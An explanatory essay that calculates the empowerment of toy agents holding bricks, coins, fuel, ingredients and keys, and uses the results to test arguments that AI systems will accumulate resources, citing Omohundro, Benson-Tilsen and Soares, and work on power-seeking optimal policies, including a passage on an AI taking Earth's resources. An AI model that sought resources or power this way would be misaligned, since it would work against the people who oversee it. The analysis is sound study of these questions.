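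By the counting rule, one more unit adds empowerment only if it lets the agent produce another outcome within its horizon, and only if the sensor registers that outcome. Four cases, calculated for this text, apply the rule to different kinds of stock:

- **Bricks.** At each step the agent lays a brick or waits. Its sensor counts the bricks it has laid, and its horizon is five steps.
- **Coins.** A room contains ten coins. At each step the agent takes one from the pile, puts one back or waits. Its sensor shows how many it holds, and its horizon is three steps.
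- **Fuel.** On an endless floor, each move burns one unit of fuel and standing still burns none. The sensor gives only the agent's position, and the horizon is five steps.
- **Ingredients.** The agent has a single step, in which it can combine two ingredients or do nothing. It can also combine an ingredient with itself. Combining doesn't use anything up, and every pair makes a different product.

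The table gives the agent's empowerment in bits.

| Units held, or kinds of ingredient | Bricks | Coins | Fuel | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 4.64 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 5.36 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 5.93 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 5.93 | 4.46 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 5.93 | 5.81 |

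### Bricks and fuel

With k bricks and a horizon of n steps, the agent can lay anywhere from zero to min(k, n) bricks, so its empowerment is log₂(min(k, n) + 1) bits. When n is 5, the first brick adds one bit, the fifth adds 0.26 bits, and the sixth adds nothing because the agent has no time to lay it.

Below that limit, the agent meets the strict test for stockpiling. If it holds two bricks, a third adds empowerment simply because the agent then has more bricks. Once it has as many as it can lay in five steps, another brick adds no empowerment.

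A pile of bricks within reach can replace part of the stock. Suppose the agent stands beside a pile and needs one step to pick up each brick. With empty hands, it can lay up to two bricks in five steps, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment. Holding five bricks still gives it 2.58 bits, so the advantage of holding them falls from 2.58 bits to 1 bit.

Fuel has the same kind of limit. With five units, the agent can reach all 61 cells within five moves. More fuel adds no empowerment because the agent can't burn it within the horizon.

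The limit remains when the sensor includes a fuel gauge. The gauge lets the agent distinguish a direct route from a detour to the same cell, which raises the number of outcomes from 61 to 91 (6.51 bits). But there are 91 outcomes whether the agent has five units of fuel or 500, because it can lower the gauge by at most five in five steps.

A greedy agent that can't refuel may also stop using the fuel it has. If it starts with eight units, it can make three moves without losing empowerment, because it can still reach 61 cells after each one. A fourth move would leave it with four units and 41 reachable cells, so it stops after the third and never burns the remaining five units. The agent has gathered nothing, though its unused fuel could look like hoarding.

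### Coins

An agent with no coins can end with any of four amounts, from zero to three. An agent with three to seven coins can end with any of seven amounts, because it can gain or lose up to three. A greedy agent that starts with no coins therefore takes three and gains no empowerment from a fourth. If it starts with all ten, it puts three back.

If the agent can't put coins back, it can end with any of eleven amounts when the pile is untouched and the horizon is ten steps, and each coin it takes reduces that number by one. Its empowerment is therefore highest when it stands beside the pile and takes nothing.

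With a three-step horizon, the agent has four possible outcomes as long as at least three coins remain in the pile, so taking the first seven coins doesn't change its empowerment. A greedy agent that breaks ties at random would eventually take seven coins and then stop. It would hold most of the coins even though it never preferred taking one to leaving it, and an experimenter who only counted its coins would wrongly conclude that it hoards.

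### Ingredients

With v kinds of ingredient, the agent can make v(v + 1)/2 different pairs or do nothing, so it has 1 + v(v + 1)/2 outcomes. Later kinds add less empowerment than earlier ones, but the gain never falls to zero. The tenth kind still adds 0.28 bits, and doubling a large collection adds nearly two bits.

A second unit of the same ingredient adds nothing, because one unit is enough for every recipe. If combining used ingredients up, the agent would need two units to combine an ingredient with itself. With four kinds of ingredient, it would then have 7 outcomes with one unit of each and 11 with either two or three of each. The rule rewards variety and gives the agent no reason to keep more copies than the recipes require.

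This formula assumes that every pair makes something different. In Little Alchemy 2, only about one combination in 75 produces anything, so a new element often adds far less than the formula implies.

### An upper limit, and how money can escape it

Since empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, an agent with |A| possible actions and a horizon of n steps has

E ≤ n × log₂|A|

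This limit holds however much the agent owns, as long as its number of actions stays the same. With two actions and five steps, the agent with the bricks can't have more than 5 bits of empowerment. It reaches only 2.58 because the sensor counts the bricks but doesn't show when the agent laid them.

With a more detailed sensor, the agent reaches the limit. Suppose it walks forward one cell at each step and can leave a brick behind it, and the sensor shows the whole row. One brick then gives 6 possible patterns, two give 16, three give 26, four give 31 and five give 32, which is 5 bits. The first brick now adds 2.58 bits, the fifth adds only 0.05, and the sixth still adds nothing.

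The limit can rise if owning more gives the agent more actions. New ingredients do this because each one makes new combinations possible. Money can do it too, if the agent can spend any amount at once. The gambler's one-step empowerment is log₂ b bits with b units, so it has no limit. At a balance of 1,000, one more unit adds about 0.0014 bits, which a small penalty would outweigh. But every doubling adds a whole bit, whether from one unit to two or from one million to two million. An agent whose wealth grew by a fixed percentage each year would therefore gain empowerment at a steady rate.

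Money of this kind is the clearest exception to the pattern in the other cases, but the exception depends on a very precise sensor. If the gambler could distinguish only amounts that differ by a factor of two, a balance of one million would give it about 20 distinguishable bets, and its empowerment would be about 4.3 bits instead of 19.9.

### What gives an agent a reason to build a reserve

A longer horizon raises the limit for anything the agent spends one unit at a time, so with a hundred steps it could use a hundred bricks. If the agent can put coins back, a longer horizon can instead remove its preference for holding a particular number of them. With five steps, it can reach all eleven amounts only if it starts with exactly five coins, but with ten steps it can reach them all from any starting amount.

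The planner can matter as much as the horizon. Ji and colleagues define an agent that maximises the discounted sum of its future empowerment:

average of Σ γᵗ × E(sₜ)

Suppose this agent has an engine that burns one unit of fuel at every step, even when it stands still. Its five-step empowerment is the same with six units as with five, but the sixth unit keeps the engine running one step longer. With γ = 0.95, the sixth unit adds 4.92 bits to the discounted sum, the eleventh adds 3.80 and the hundred-and-first adds 0.04. Without discounting, every unit after the fifth would add 5.93 bits.

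This depends on the agent using fuel even when it stands still. If standing still used no fuel, the agent could keep five units forever and have the highest possible empowerment at every step, so a sixth unit would add nothing even to the sum over steps. Looking far ahead gives the agent a reason to stockpile only if its options will shrink without a reserve.

Unreliable items give the agent a reason to carry spares. Suppose an agent at a locked door can stay or try to go through, and its sensor shows only which side of the door it is on. Each key it carries has a 50% chance of breaking without opening the lock, and the agent has time to try them all.

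| Keys | Chance of getting through | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.90 |

A perfectly reliable key would give the agent one bit of empowerment, and a second key would add nothing. If keys can fail, each spare adds a little, but the total never reaches one bit. The same is true if a thief might take each key independently. If a thief instead takes the whole bag half the time, the agent has 0.32 bits however many keys are in the bag.

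Competition is another possible motive. According to Salge and colleagues, when several agents share a world and each maximises its own empowerment, in some worlds one can gain only at another's expense, while in others they all end up with high empowerment. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that agents will want to acquire resources quickly, partly to use them for longer and partly to stop others from using them.

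A rival can increase how much empowerment an agent gains by refuelling now instead of later. Suppose the agent is beside a fuel depot with an empty tank, standing still again uses no fuel, and filling the tank takes one step. If the agent fills up now, it will have 61 cells in reach on the next turn. If it waits and the depot still has fuel, it will have 41, because it can fill up later and then make four moves. Filling up now therefore adds 0.57 bits of empowerment over waiting. But if a rival is about to empty the depot, waiting would leave the agent with a single cell in reach, so filling up now adds 5.93 bits.

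The rival makes filling up more urgent, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a use for more than five units. Extra fuel would be useful if the agent also burned fuel constantly and added up its future empowerment, because the rival would keep it from counting on refilling later. Taking fuel to deprive the rival would help only if the rival's movements limited what the agent could do.

### Whether more resources always mean more options

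A general argument holds that any agent that keeps its options open will accumulate resources. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. An extra unit of a resource never takes options away.
2. An extra unit always adds at least one option.
3. An agent that keeps its options open prefers states with more options.
4. The agent will therefore take another unit whenever it can, however much it already has.

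In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) listed acquiring resources among the drives he expected intelligent systems to have. He argued in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009, transcript) that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so even a robot built to play chess would try to obtain more of them. His claim supports the first two premises, but it is about agents with goals and doesn't mention empowerment. The third premise is true of an empowerment-driven agent by definition, at least in a deterministic world where its planner follows the outcome count.

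An agent with all ten coins has fewer outcomes than one with five, which contradicts the first premise. A defender can fairly reply that this happens because the rules let the agent put back only one coin at a time. If it could put back any number at once, it would have 4 outcomes with no coins and 11 with seven or more, and extra coins would never reduce the number of outcomes. But the eighth coin would still add none, so the second premise would fail.

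The bricks and the fuel contradict the second premise, that each extra unit adds an option. Beyond the limit, another brick or unit of fuel adds no options, though it doesn't remove any either. The ingredients satisfy the premise for new kinds but not for further copies of the same kind.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a formal version of the resource claim. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's goal assigns a value to the final state of each one. Some actions require resources, and others produce them. They state the first premise, that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action".

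Their theorems treat the first and second premises separately. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and can take resources from it and eventually recover the resources it used to do so, as with solar panels. If it can do this without disturbing a plan that is already optimal, then at least one optimal plan includes taking the resources. The agent is certain to take them only if they let it achieve a better result than it could without any outside resources, because otherwise some optimal plan leaves them alone.

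The same condition appears in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the Bit Universe. Each region contains bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. They prove that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. The proof assumes that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as there are bits in that region. If they contained only three 0s, the agent would have no use for more than three units of energy.

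They also answer the objection that a powerful AI system would leave Earth alone because space has far more energy. They argue that such a system would still take what it could from Earth unless the drawbacks outweighed the gain. This reply is reasonable if the system has a use for the extra energy. The agents with bricks and fuel can use only what fits within five steps, so they gain nothing from taking more, and even a small drawback would outweigh that.

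*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a related formal result about POWER, an optimal agent's average reward over many reward functions. It represents each way of behaving by how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the ways of behaving available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with some states swapped, then the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" means that across all possible shuffles of the rewards among the states, the first state has more POWER at least as often as the second.

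The result shows that more options mean more POWER, but not that more units mean more options. It also doesn't fully establish the third premise for agents with ordinary goals. In one counterexample, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions.

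Another theorem limits how much a resource can change the agent's POWER if the agent can pick it up and put it down again. If all rewards lie between b and c, and two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, one coin changes the agent's POWER by at most 0.01, and all ten change it by at most 0.10.

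If the agent can't put coins back, its POWER, like its empowerment, is higher when the pile is untouched than when it has taken every coin. Suppose the reward for each amount is a random number between 0 and 1, and only the long-run average reward matters. An agent beside the untouched pile can settle on the best of eleven amounts, so its POWER is 11/12. An agent with all ten coins has no choice left, so its POWER is 1/2. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* only conjectures that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources.

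A defender can object that these coins don't buy anything. Suppose a shop sells three different items for one, two and four coins. Each extra coin lets the agent afford one more combination of purchases, up to eight combinations with seven coins. An eighth coin adds nothing unless the shop has more to sell. Real money can buy far more than three things, and Omohundro's basic resources have even more uses. The second premise is therefore quite plausible for an agent that plans far ahead and can spend large amounts at once, but it poorly describes an agent that can lay only one brick at a time and looks five steps ahead.

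The defender can also point out that an agent with no reason to take more also has no reason to leave it for others. If taking another unit carries no penalty and changes nothing, taking it and leaving it are equally good, and the tie-breaking rule decides. The agent in the coin example could end up with seven of the ten coins this way. Even a small penalty for taking a coin would stop it.
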